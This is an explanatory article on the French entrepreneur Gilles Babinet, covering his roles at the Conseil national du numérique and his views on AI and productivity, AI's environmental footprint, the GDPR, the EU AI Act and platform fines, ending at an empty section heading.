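# Gilles Babinet's public views on artificial intelligence and his role in France's Conseil national du numérique

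## Gilles Babinet and the Conseil national du numérique

Gilles Babinet, born in Paris in 1967, is a French entrepreneur and author who has advised governments on digital policy since 2011. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can make the economy more productive and less wasteful, but that France and Europe will gain little from it unless firms and public bodies connect their data and reorganise their work. He also thinks that regulators consider the risks of using data more carefully than what is lost by leaving it unused. His views are influential in French policy largely because of the offices he has held. He was the first president of the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), the government's advisory council on digital matters, and its co-president from 2021 until the government replaced the council in 2025. Neither post gave him decision-making power, but both gave him access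 to ministers, parliamentary committees and the press, under French presidents with quite different politics.

### From business to the first presidency

Babinet left school at fifteen and passed the baccalauréat at twenty as an independent candidate. In a press file on its new members, the Conseil national du numérique (2021) introduced him as self-taught and an entrepreneur since the age of 22. His first company, Escalade Industrie, did building work at height. He then started Absolut, a design and consulting business, followed by Musiwave, which sold music for mobile phones. He sold Musiwave in 2006 for €139 million (some accounts give the same figure in dollars). Captain Dash, the company closest to his later subject, made software that gathered a client's business figures into one dashboard alongside outside data such as the weather, road traffic and holiday dates.

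Babinet was still running Captain Dash when he took public office. The Conseil national du numérique listed him in its declaration of members' interests as the company's president from 2010 to 2018 and as a venture partner at the investment firm Ventech until 2011.

President Nicolas Sarkozy installed the council on 27 April 2011, according to a ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The decree creating it is dated 29 April. In *Question écrite n° 109335*, the Socialist deputy Christian Eckert asked the government to define the council's powers. The industry ministry replied that the council was purely consultative. Its eighteen members, whom the President named by decree, could give an opinion on a draft law or regulation when the government asked for one. They could also make recommendations on the digital economy on their own initiative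 and contribute to longer-range thinking about the sector. The ministry's examples of opinions from 2011 concerned telecoms rules, a planned tax on online advertising and support for young innovative companies, and none concerned AI.

All eighteen members came from the industry: equipment makers, telecoms networks, software publishers, online commerce and social networks. In a written question, another deputy regretted that consumers and elected officials had no seat and warned of conflicts of interest. She criticized the council's design and did not accuse any member of misconduct. Still, its president was selling data software at the time, which is a fair illustration of her concern.

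### Why he left in 2012

Accounts differ on when the first presidency ended. The biography on Gilles Babinet's website gives him a fourteen-month term from April 2011, which would have ended in June 2012. The author's note in Babinet (2013), a study for the think tank Institut Montaigne, gives April 2012 as the end of his term. Neither gives a reason for his departure.

The council's reorganisation cannot have ended Babinet's presidency, because Patrick Bertrand had already succeeded him when the new Socialist government remade it that December. A political quarrel with that government also seems unlikely, since its digital minister, Fleur Pellerin, appointed him France's "Digital Champion", an envoy who represents the country on digital questions at the European Commission. If he stayed until June, he may simply have left the presidency for that post. If he left in April, the European post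 does not explain his departure as well, because Pellerin did not become a minister until May.

### A wider council, with less choice over its president

In July 2012, the Ministère du Redressement productif's *Le Gouvernement nomme Jean-Baptiste SOUFRON Secrétaire général du Conseil National du Numérique* (2012) announced Soufron's appointment and a consultation on the council's role. The consultation led to a new decree, which President François Hollande signed on 13 December to replace the 2011 text. The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (2012) allowed the council to take up any question about the effect of digital technology on society as well as the economy. Membership rose to thirty, with equal numbers of women and men. The council's opinions remained non-binding, and the government could consult it on a draft text but had no duty to do so.

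Two months later, the new president, Benoît Thieulin, defended the new council before a parliamentary committee, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2013) records. The committee's chairman, François Brottes, asked him whether so large a council would be useful. Thieulin praised the work of Babinet and Bertrand but thought that the first council had reflected too little of the sector's diversity, which made it harder for it to advise the government and explain digital technology to the public. The deputy Laure de La Raudière found this harsh and pointed out that the first council had done interesting work on schools. She also asked whether Thieulin would be as free to contradict the government as his predecessors, since the head of state had appointed him, whereas the first council's members had elected their own presidents.

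That question also applies to Babinet's later offices. His fellow members chose him as president in 2011, but the Prime Minister chose the members of the council he later returned to.

### Return in 2018, co-presidency in 2021

A further decree, of 8 December 2017, was the council's legal basis for the rest of its existence. It placed the council under the minister for digital affairs and set two-year terms. Salwa Toko, who ran an association promoting women in computing, became president in 2018, and at the first plenary meeting, on 4 July, she announced that Babinet would be vice-president. The Conseil national du numérique's *Nouvellement constitué, le collège du CNNum se réunit en plénière* (2018) lists ten of the thirty members as coming from the digital economy, ten from the academic world and ten from local, national or European digital projects. Babinet was listed among the academics,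 which was not the obvious category for someone with his career, although he had become an associate professor at Sciences Po, the Paris political-science university, that year.

In February 2021 the government reorganised the council again and appointed Babinet and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, then chief executive of the bank Crédit du Nord, to head it jointly. He is still listed as vice-president, his earlier title, in some documents. The college shrank to seventeen appointed members and four parliamentarians. It now included philosophers, a psychiatrist, a sociologist of digital practices and a linguist who works on conversational machines, alongside the entrepreneurs and lawyers.

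The co-presidents explained the council's purpose to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 May 2021, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Bâtir et promouvoir une souveraineté numérique nationale et européenne* (2021). Mercadal-Delasalles described a "pas de côté", a step aside from the race to deploy digital tools, to ask how those tools affect people's relation to knowledge, truth, institutions, one another and the living world. She warned the deputies that the council would not tell them how to regulate platforms, because the state already had experts for that, but it would take up particular subjects if the government asked. AI would be one topic among others, handled by the same method.

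Babinet endorsed this without reservation. The choice makes his influence difficult to measure. A council's opinion on a bill can be compared with the final law, but it is much harder to tell whether its books, debates and interviews changed how the public thinks about technology.

### Replacement in 2025

On 12 June 2025, at the Paris technology fair VivaTech, the minister for AI and digital affairs, Clara Chappaz, announced the council's successor, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Anne Bouverot, the President's special envoy for the AI summit held in Paris that February, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the national cybersecurity agency, took over from Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles. ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum* reported that the government asked Babinet to extend Café IA, the old council's programme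 of local discussions about AI, across the country. That mission became his public role, but he is not among the new council's seventeen listed members, who include its two co-presidents. The senator Patrick Chaize is the only person on both that list and the old council's list of February 2021.

The council's members were replaced, but no decree abolished the council and founded another. The *Note d'intention* of its successor, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), presents it as the same institution, renamed by a decree of 4 September 2025 that amended the 2017 decree. The OECD's *Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technology* (2026) also gives 2017 as the council's starting year. CIANum remains advisory, but the government put AI first in its title and tied it more closely to state planning through the network of the High Commission for Strategy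 and Planning.

### The books, and what he said about data before generative AI

Babinet's six main books run from general accounts of the digital revolution to one specifically about AI.

- *L'Ère numérique, un nouvel âge de l'humanité* (2014): digital technology is shaking five domains at once, namely education, health care, knowledge, production and the state.
- *Big Data, penser l'homme et le monde autrement* (2015): the analysis of very large data sets opens up new uses and a new way of looking at people and the world, and it brings ethical problems of machine learning and automation with it.
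- *Transformation digitale, l'avènement des plateformes* (2016): traditional companies have to transform themselves, and the most successful start-ups and platforms offer models for doing it.
- *Refondre les politiques publiques avec le numérique* (2020): the state, local authorities and hospitals are struggling with digital change, and they should use it to rebuild public policy.
- *Comment les hippies, Dieu et la science ont inventé Internet* (2023): the internet grew out of a culture, with counterculture and religious belief in it as well as science.
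- *Green IA* (2024): AI can help the economy to cut its emissions.

*Refondre* appeared in November 2020, according to Dunod's author page, *Gilles Babinet*. By then Babinet had a settled position on data, most of which predates ChatGPT by years. He sees data as a productive resource that does good when people combine it and use it across a whole field, and he thinks institutions designed before it existed tend to get in the way. Captain Dash applied this idea commercially on a small scale. In 2015 he applied it to medicine, helping to bring the drug company Roche into Epidemium, a programme for analysing cancer data at the open laboratory La Paillasse. That same year, the Institut Montaigne published a report on big data and connected objects by a working group he co-chaired. The report examined what kind of regulation would let such uses develop.

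At the 2013 hearing, the deputy Frédérique Massat read out a recent statement in which Babinet called for the closure of the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, describing it as "an enemy of the nation" because of its excessive regulation. In May 2021 he was milder but still critical. He told the deputies that he disagreed with the positions commonly taken by the CNIL and by the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, on matters such as the Health Data Hub, the national platform for research on health records. He said that risks had to be weighed against benefits and that everyone should be able to use the tools of the very large cloud providers. He granted that someone might exploit such data for intelligence purposes and that this problem needed an answer, but he did not offer one there.

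At the same hearing, Babinet gave a short version of the argument in *Refondre*. He disliked the word "dématérialisation", the usual French term for putting public services online, because it suggests moving old procedures onto a screen without rethinking them. His view of what technology requires is more about organisation than machines, which helps to explain his impatience with the debate at the time over giving AI systems legal personality. He dismissed the proposal as a lawyers' quarrel and blamed it on dystopian futurologists who had never written code. This criticises the proposal's supporters but does not address who pays when an autonomous system causes damage. Mercadal-Delasalles partly answered that question a moment later when she said that people build these systems and that people must answer for them.

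### What kind of evidence there is

Some of the evidence for Babinet's views comes from books, articles and studies that he signed. Parliamentary minutes are less direct. They follow the speakers closely, but they are edited and contain errors. The minutes of May 2021, for example, list the session as starting at eleven o'clock and then record it opening at ten past ten. Seminar summaries are less direct still, because a rapporteur condenses what Babinet argued. The argument may be his, but the wording is the rapporteur's and can't be quoted as Babinet's. The remark about the CNIL is also second-hand, since the minutes record a deputy quoting him. The record of his first presidency is incomplete too. In February 2013 another deputy, Jeanine Dubié, asked why most of the first council's decisions were no longer on its website.

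In its internal rules of October 2018, the Conseil national du numérique (2018) required decisions to be made collectively, by majority vote in a plenary meeting with at least half the members taking part. The president, vice-presidents and secretary general could speak in its name. Babinet could therefore speak for the council, and listeners could easily take any remark of his for its position. Twice in the 2021 hearing, on digital sovereignty and on a European defence capability independent of NATO, he told the deputies that he was speaking personally. The first time, he explained that the council had not yet taken a position. By contrast, both co-presidents signed the foreword to the Conseil national du numérique's *Civilisation numérique* with their titles. The foreword is good evidence of what Babinet was willing to endorse in office, but weaker evidence of which ideas in it were his.

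## AI, productivity and the environment

Babinet expects AI to raise productivity, meaning output per hour worked. He thinks most of the gain will come from changes in how firms work with one another, with less coming from faster work on individual tasks. He made this argument on 2 February 2024 at a seminar run by two Sciences Po research centres, Cevipof (politics) and OFCE (economics). The seminar's minutes, Cevipof-OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), give his reasoning in a rapporteur's words.

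### Why the gains have been slow

Babinet's starting point was his frustration that people in his industry talk of a digital revolution, though he had seen no productivity gains from it since the late 1990s. Without such gains, he argued, there is no revolution. His claim is too strong for the United States, where output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year between about 1995 and 2004, partly thanks to computers. But the slowdown in productivity growth is real. In *Intelligence artificielle*, the economists Cette and Chaney (2024) also start from this slowdown and the hope that AI will end it.

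According to the minutes, he then mentioned a famous contest between "Brennan Johnson" and "Anthony Gordon". These are evidently Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who have argued about this question since at least 2013. A footnote in the minutes spells Brynjolfsson's name correctly.

Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that electricity, the combustion engine and running water transformed life in a way that can happen only once. In his view, computers brought a much smaller boost, which faded after 2004, and an ageing population and stalled progress in education now hold growth back. Brynjolfsson thinks the gains are delayed. With Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, he described a "J-curve" in which measured productivity looks poor before it rises, because firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on training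 and new procedures, which the statistics barely count as investment. He has bet Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s.

Babinet noted that even Gordon now concedes that something is probably happening with AI. Babinet's own explanation, which is close to Brynjolfsson's, is that technology spreads only as fast as skills and social organisation allow. His example was the combustion engine, which took fifty years to go from invention to general use. He therefore thought it pointless to judge AI over six months.

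This argument can explain away any disappointing productivity figure by saying that society has not adapted yet. Brynjolfsson's bet has a date, whereas Babinet gave none at the seminar. He did say where the gains should appear, which makes his argument easier to test.

### Joining data

Babinet thinks the productivity gains from AI should appear at the boundaries between firms and between stages of production. Industrial firms split work into specialised steps, each with its own staff, software and records. He says the value now lies in understanding and managing the whole process, and that AI helps by joining data (his word is "soudure", welding) so that someone can follow a product from start to finish.

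Steel was his main example. He said that by 2030 a significant part of steelmakers' value will come from recycling, at a rate of 60%, though the minutes do not specify what the 60% measures. Recyclers need to know what is in their scrap because copper from wiring, for instance, weakens new steel and is very hard to remove. A steelmaker that knew the original composition of a scrapped beam or car door could make better use of it. That requires records from the original mill, the manufacturer, the demolition firm and the scrap dealer, who now have little reason to share them. Babinet wanted the heavy industries around Dunkirk to combine their data in this way.

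Firms usually share data by building an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one firm's software to request data from another's. Babinet called this very complicated and said that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, can avoid the difficulty because they work with large amounts of unsorted data. This is plausible for contracts, invoices and maintenance notes, which every firm writes differently.

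His evidence for this was weak. He said that language models now beat the weather services at forecasting. The AI systems that had done so by then, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, are not language models, and they did not learn from unsorted data. GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather records that European meteorologists had already checked and put into a consistent format. If anything, this suggests that somebody still has to join the data first.

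Another speaker, the lawyer David Forest, noted that data from different sources fall under different legal regimes and that tracing carbon through a supply chain can expose business secrets. Babinet had already conceded part of this. He said that subcontracting makes money from one side knowing more than the other, whereas the new model requires both sides to share what they know, and he described getting them to do so as a challenge for behavioural economics. Ordinary self-interest is also an obstacle that language models do not remove, because a customer who can see a supplier's costs will soon demand lower prices.

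### Idle cars and offices

In the discussion that followed, Babinet raised the utilisation rate ("taux de charge"), the share of available time an asset is in use. He put it at 6% for a car and 10% for a service company's offices. The minutes give no source for either figure. The car figure is believable, at about 86 minutes a day. The office figure is equivalent to about 17 hours a week, so desks would have to be empty for much of the working day as well as at night and at weekends.

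His solution for cars was self-driving vehicles available by subscription, similar to Uber. In a hypothetical example, if 100 private cars are each in use 6% of the time, they provide a total of 144 hours of driving a day. A shared car in use 30% of the time provides 7.2 hours a day, so 20 shared cars could provide the same hours of driving as the 100 private ones.

But people don't spread their journeys evenly over the day. Suppose that 25 of the original hundred cars are on the road at the busiest moment of the morning. Twenty shared cars cannot carry those people unless some of them travel together. Shared cars also have to drive empty from one passenger to the next. If one moving car in four is empty, the fleet needs about 34 cars to get through the rush hour, a third of the original number instead of a fifth. Total driving rises from 144 hours to 192, so the city gets more traffic, although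 it needs much less parking.

Factories would not make two-thirds fewer cars either, because a car that drives several times as far wears out sooner. Babinet's economic argument also has a gap, since a higher utilisation rate improves the return on capital, but the stagnation he began with is in output per hour of work. Removing the driver does raise output per hour, at least for taxis, but he did not explain how using offices more would raise it.

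### The forecast of June 2025

Sixteen months later he was far more confident. On 4 June 2025 he told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that AI was the greatest upheaval our civilisation had ever faced. He said that even if the technology stopped developing now, it would bring unprecedented levels of productivity in the medium term, and that society was not at all prepared (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2025).

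In 2024 Babinet asked whether AI would deliver the gains that the digital economy had promised, and pointed to contradictory studies. In 2025 he answered yes, though his explanation of how the gains would come about was the same. His remark about frozen technology follows from that explanation, because if organisation is what holds productivity back, existing AI could still raise it a great deal. He still expected a delay, and "medium term" does not specify a year.

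The new element is the size of the gain, but his wording is ambiguous. Any economy with growing productivity keeps reaching unprecedented levels of it. If he meant unprecedented growth, he was making a very strong claim, because French output per hour grew by roughly 5% a year in the decades after the Second World War.

### What the evidence supported in 2024

The OFCE economist Céline Antonin had opened the 2024 seminar with two studies that were then among the best available. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a company selling business software to small firms. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. Novices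 and the least skilled improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an experiment with 453 graduates in jobs such as marketing, consulting and human resources. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. That group took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher.

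Babinet replied that the research was contradictory, because some studies found that weaker workers gained most while others found that highly qualified people, such as specialised lawyers, would be the most affected. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns differences between workers in the same job and the second concerns differences between jobs.

It is harder to estimate how much richer a country becomes when individual tasks get faster, and economists using the same evidence reached very different answers. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that firms would find it profitable to hand about 4.6% of tasks to AI within ten years. He used the two studies' average saving of 27% in labour costs, which is about 14% of the total cost of those tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade,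 on a measure that counts capital as well as labour.

The French AI Commission, which advised the government on generative AI and included Babinet, was much more hopeful. In its March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, it estimated that if AI raised productivity as much as computers did in the late 1990s or electricity did in the 1920s, annual growth would be 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points higher, and French GDP would be €250 billion to €420 billion larger after ten years. The commission thought AI could directly replace only about 5% of jobs, and it expected firms that adopted AI to create more jobs than they cut.

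Babinet's theory is a reason to prefer the commission's method. Acemoglu counts the savings on existing tasks, which leaves out whatever firms gain by reorganising. But the commission assumed that firms would reorganise on the historical scale, which is the point in dispute. Its programme was also expensive, at about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. At a parliamentary hearing on the report, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the Senate's foresight delegation raised the issue of the strain on public finances. Even the commission's upper estimate is well below postwar growth, so it does not support Babinet's forecast a year later, if he meant growth.

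### Firms and jobs in 2025 and 2026

Chopard, Cotet and colleagues reviewed the newer research for the French Treasury in *L'intelligence artificielle, quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (2026). Studies still found productivity gains on particular tasks, from 14% for customer-service agents to 26% for software developers. Chopard and colleagues warned that these figures may be too low, since most of the experiments used now outdated models. They considered the size of the gains for whole economies uncertain and a J-curve possible.

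One survey they cite, *Firm Data on AI* by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026), covered nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be welcome but not unprecedented.

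National employment figures also show no clear effect from AI. Of five recent estimates that the Treasury paper compares, three showed no effect on total employment, one showed a fall in Britain, and one ranged from no effect to a small rise in Europe. These estimates are limited evidence about productivity. Employment can hold steady because AI has changed little, or because firms that become more productive cut their prices, sell more and keep their staff.

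AI may be reducing employment among young people. In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. French unemployment among those aged 15 to 24 rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026, though a weak economy may explain much of the rise.

Low adoption is the evidence that best fits Babinet's account. Only 18% of French firms used AI in 2025, against about 20% across the European Union. The share was 59% in information and communication and 9% in construction. AI cannot have transformed production yet if four firms in five don't use it. The evidence up to mid-2026 therefore fits his argument about delay and Acemoglu's small estimate equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare firms that connected their data and reorganised with firms that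 only bought the software. They would also have to account for productive firms tending to adopt AI first.

### *Green IA* and AI's own footprint

In 2024 Babinet made the same argument about the environment. At the seminar he had already remarked on how similar environmental and data problems are, and recycled steel is an example of both. According to the publisher's description of Babinet's *Green IA*, climate and biodiversity are systems in which many factors act at once, and AI's great strength is making trade-offs among them cheaply. That May he argued in the newspaper *Les Echos* that France should bet on AI in the service of ecology. The CNFPT's *3ème concours d'administrateur territorial* (2025), a recruitment exam for senior local-government posts, included the column in the candidates' reading.

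The book covers transport, supply chains, agriculture, energy, the circular economy and services. *Impacts de l'intelligence artificielle* (rapporteurs Tatot and Vermot Desroches, 2024), an opinion of the Conseil économique, social et environnemental, a consultative assembly, gives examples for most of these areas.

- **Transport:** AI can predict traffic street by street and adjust the lights. It can also match passengers with shared vehicles.
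- **Supply chains:** Better forecasts let firms plan production and deliveries with less waste.
- **Agriculture:** Sensors and software can tell a farmer how much water and fertiliser each part of a field needs.
- **Energy:** Grid operators can balance wind and solar power against demand and shift the charging of electric cars to better hours.
- **Circular economy:** Rotterdam put sensors on more than 6,000 bins, aiming to replace 203 fixed collection rounds with 165 flexible ones and to cut the distance driven by 20%. Cameras and robots can also sort waste, more easily from building sites than from households.
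- **Services:** Building managers can find wasted heating and lighting and plan repairs before equipment fails.

Many of these are plans or possibilities, and the Rotterdam figures are targets. The broadest figure in the opinion, a 5% to 10% cut in an organisation's emissions, comes from Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on such projects. According to an Assemblée nationale paper on AI's carbon footprint, environmentally useful applications exist but are a minority.

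The main objection is that AI itself uses a lot of electricity and that efficiency does not necessarily reduce total consumption. Tatot and Vermot Desroches give Google as an example. The company said it got three times as much computing from the same electricity as five years earlier, yet its electricity consumption doubled between 2018 and 2022. This is a rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient. It can also occur outside data centres. If self-driving cars make travel cheap and effortless, people will probably travel more, and some will stop taking the train.

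In the description of his course at HEC Paris, a business school, Babinet calls for a "non-Manichean approach" in which changes in use and in technology work together. According to the speakers' agency A-Speakers, his talks treat AI's own footprint separately from its environmental uses and present the benefits as dependent on cultural, regulatory and technical change. Audible's interview about the book, *Défis et opportunités de l'IA dans la transition écologique avec Gilles Babinet*, adds that industry and education would have to rethink their processes.

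The reply is reasonable, but it leaves AI a smaller role. If regulation has to stop people from spending the savings on more consumption, then much of the environmental benefit comes from a carbon price or a limit on emissions, and AI makes it cheaper to comply. The AI Commission took a similar position. *L'IA et l'avenir du service public*, a Senate report by Blanc, Havet and Lavarde, quotes its recommendation that France become a pioneer of AI for the planet.

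Figures published since the book support both sides. According to Sopra Steria (2025), citing the International Energy Agency, the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and are projected to use 945 in 2030. The 2024 figure is about 1.5% of world consumption and includes data-centre work other than AI. A single use of AI has a very small footprint by comparison. The Université de Bordeaux gives 1.14 grams of CO₂ and five centilitres of water for a page of text from a model made by the French company Mistral. The growth comes from the number of uses, and from heavier ones such as images and long documents.

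On the other side, *Impacts environnementaux du numérique* (Gangloff, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that widespread adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by far more than data centres produce, which is close to Babinet's thesis. The agency's report, *Energy and AI* (2025), added that these cuts would still be far smaller than what is needed to address climate change, and that nothing yet guaranteed such adoption.

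The comparison also mixes different technologies. Software that plans a bin lorry's route or adjusts a building's heating is often a small, specialised model that needs little computing. Generative AI accounts for much of the concern about growth, and a teaching module from Café IA (2025), a programme launched by Babinet's council, warns that its environmental impact may be much greater than that of other AI. Savings from small models therefore don't justify unlimited use of large ones. Babinet has a better case for large models where they do something small ones cannot, such as reading the incompatible records of a steel supply chain, but they must save more emissions there than running them produces.

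## Regulation, data and European dependence

Babinet wants firms to combine their data, but doing so raises issues under privacy, competition and AI law. He has attacked some of these laws and called for much tougher enforcement of others. Broadly, he wants binding rules and heavy penalties for very large companies. He objects when a rule is expensive for small firms or when authorities apply it differently from one country to the next.

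### Law, ethics and the GDPR

At the February 2024 seminar, an economist in the audience raised "ethics by design", the idea that engineers should build ethical checks into AI systems. According to the Cevipof-OFCE minutes, Babinet replied that, in Marxist terms, ethics committees tilt the balance towards capital, because they never go beyond the company's own interests. He believed in law more than in ethics. The law professor Winston Maxwell answered that fundamental rights were what counted and that ethics by design was a way of making a company ask itself questions. Maxwell's point is fair, since no law can foresee every design choice, but an ethics committee has no power to fine the company it works for.

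Babinet thought the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, had good foundations, but he complained that enforcement differed widely between Ireland and France. This matters because the authority in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases, and many of the largest American platforms have theirs in Ireland. He also said that lawmakers had overlooked very small firms, whose compliance costs were so high that the EU lost a point of GDP.

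The minutes contain no source for that figure, and it looks too high. EU output was about €17 trillion in 2023, so one percent of that is about €170 billion. The EU has roughly 30 million firms with fewer than ten employees, many of them just one person. If these firms bore the whole loss, they would lose an average of well over €5,000 each. A medical practice or an online shop might spend that much once, but it is very unlikely that every plumber would, and certainly not every year.

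Economists have found that the GDPR imposed costs on firms. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that it cut profits by 8% and sales by 2% at the firms exposed to it. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones lost little. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used a cloud provider's records and found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to comparable American firms, about what a 20% rise in the price of data might have caused. These results can't be converted directly into GDP, because one firm's lost sales may go to another. They are much stronger evidence for Babinet's point about small firms than for his number.

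His 2013 attack on the CNIL, which now enforces the GDPR in France, was far harsher, but its exact wording is uncertain. The deputy who read it out in parliament said Babinet had called for the CNIL to be closed, whereas a written question in the records of the Assemblée nationale quotes an interview with the magazine *L'Usine nouvelle* in which he said it should be either deeply reformed or closed. He did not ask for deep reform or closure at the 2021 hearing.

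### The AI Act

On 30 June 2023 a group of European business figures published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an open letter against the draft AI Act. Babinet signed it, and the list of signatories gives his title as co-chairman of the Conseil national du numérique. Most of the others ran or financed companies. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) names the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist among the signatories. The three founders of Mistral also signed. One of the organisers, the former digital minister Cédric O, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral, but the list describes him only as a former minister.

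The signatories objected mainly to the European Parliament's version. The Commission's original draft set duties according to use, so that software for sorting job applications would face stricter rules than a spam filter. Parliament added duties that applied, regardless of use, to the makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. Cédric O told Reuters, in a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that Parliament had moved from regulating risks to regulating a technology. The signatories predicted that innovative companies and investors would leave Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body, which would develop them in dialogue with business and revise them as the technology changed.

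They did accept some duties, but more firmly in English than in German. In the English text, care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release are "requirements that must be enforced". In the German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), transparency, labels and tests are only essential aspects that must of course be examined.

By November, France, Germany and Italy were resisting Parliament's amendments, and negotiators were moving towards a voluntary code of conduct for model makers. Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) argued against this in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, published in *Le Monde* with eleven other AI specialists. They wrote that foundation models are unreliable and that even their designers don't understand exactly how they work. If the law exempted the designers,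 they argued, the European manufacturers and small firms that build on these models would be responsible for faults they could neither see nor fix. They wanted model makers to document their models properly and have independent experts test them before release and regularly afterwards. They thought compliance would also give Europe's new model makers a mark of trust with commercial value.

Bengio and colleagues have the better argument on who should bear the costs, and Babinet's own complaint about the GDPR helps support it. One company can test a model once, whereas thousands of small customers would each have to repeat the test with less information. The open letter's signatories had a stronger point about timing, since lawmakers in 2023 were writing rules for a product the public had known for about seven months.

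The law the EU adopted in June 2024 gave each side part of what it wanted. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, give the necessary information to firms that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models, which the law identifies mainly by the amount of computing used in training, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice fills in the details, much as the open letter's signatories had wanted, but the duties are binding.

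These duties have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, the heads of 44 companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay to the Act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone other parts of the law. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The omnibus was still a proposal when the French Sénat adopted its *Résolution européenne* (2026) on 19 June. Confrontations Europe's *Avant de simplifier, regardons les angles morts de la législation* (2026) pointed out that the package would also amend the GDPR. Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *L’omnibus numérique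 européen*, called the package a risk to citizens' digital rights.

In January 2024 Babinet took part in a round table on Europe's place in the AI race that covered the AI Act, among other subjects. Club Choiseul Innovation's summary, *Quelle place pour l’Europe dans la course à l’IA ?* (2024), supports rules based on use and raises concerns about compliance costs for model makers, as did the open letter. The summary is a collective text from a panel that also included Google France's secretary general, so it may not reflect Babinet's own views. In June 2025 he told deputies of the Assemblée nationale that the EU's digital laws, including to some extent the AI Act, rested on sound principles but that Europe was not fully applying them.

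This was a noticeable change of tone, though not a retraction. He was talking about disinformation and platforms, not foundation models, and most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Vincent Champain, a think tank president who spoke alongside him, was more critical of the Act. He claimed it made the AI-generated video shown at the start of the session theoretically impossible to produce in Europe. In fact, the Act requires people who publish deepfakes to label them and does not ban the tools for making them.

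Babinet took no position in the 2021 and 2025 hearings or at the 2024 seminar on whether humans could lose control of AI or whether it could cause human extinction.

Babinet has been cautious on copyright. In June 2025 he told a deputy who asked about intellectual property that courts in Japan and the United States were reaching opposite conclusions, and that a stable legal framework might take a decade of lawsuits. To illustrate publishers' mixed interests, he said the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI while announcing a partnership with Anthropic, though the newspaper's partner was in fact Amazon. *L'entreprise 5.0* (Michallet and Garnier, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Sénat passed a bill under which courts would presume that AI providers had used cultural works. Creators would no longer have to prove what went into a model, which they can rarely see.

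### Fines and deceptive design

Babinet was much more combative about social networks. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In June 2025 he told the deputies that the Commission was hesitant to impose such fines because it feared a confrontation with the United States and accusations of censorship from Vice-President J. D. Vance. He wanted fines large enough to deter companies, and larger still for those that appealed and lost, to discourage them from paying lawyers to prolong cases. The EU's Court of Justice can already raise a fine on appeal, but it rarely does.

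As evidence that fines are too low, Babinet said that a technology giant's share price goes up on the day it is fined. Facebook's shares did rise in July 2019 on reports of a $5 billion settlement with the American authorities. But a rise only means that investors had feared worse, and they may already have marked the shares down. A better test of whether a fine is high enough is whether the company changes its behaviour.

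Six months after the hearing, the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million on X, formerly Twitter, partly because X sold blue check marks that users could take as proof of a verified identity. Babinet had asked for penalties for this type of deceptive design, often called a "dark pattern". His example was the cookie banner that makes it much easier to accept tracking than to refuse it. In January 2022, well before Babinet's request, the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over such banners, and Google then added a button to refuse everything. The omnibus would write one-click refusal into EU law.

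### Interchangeable algorithms

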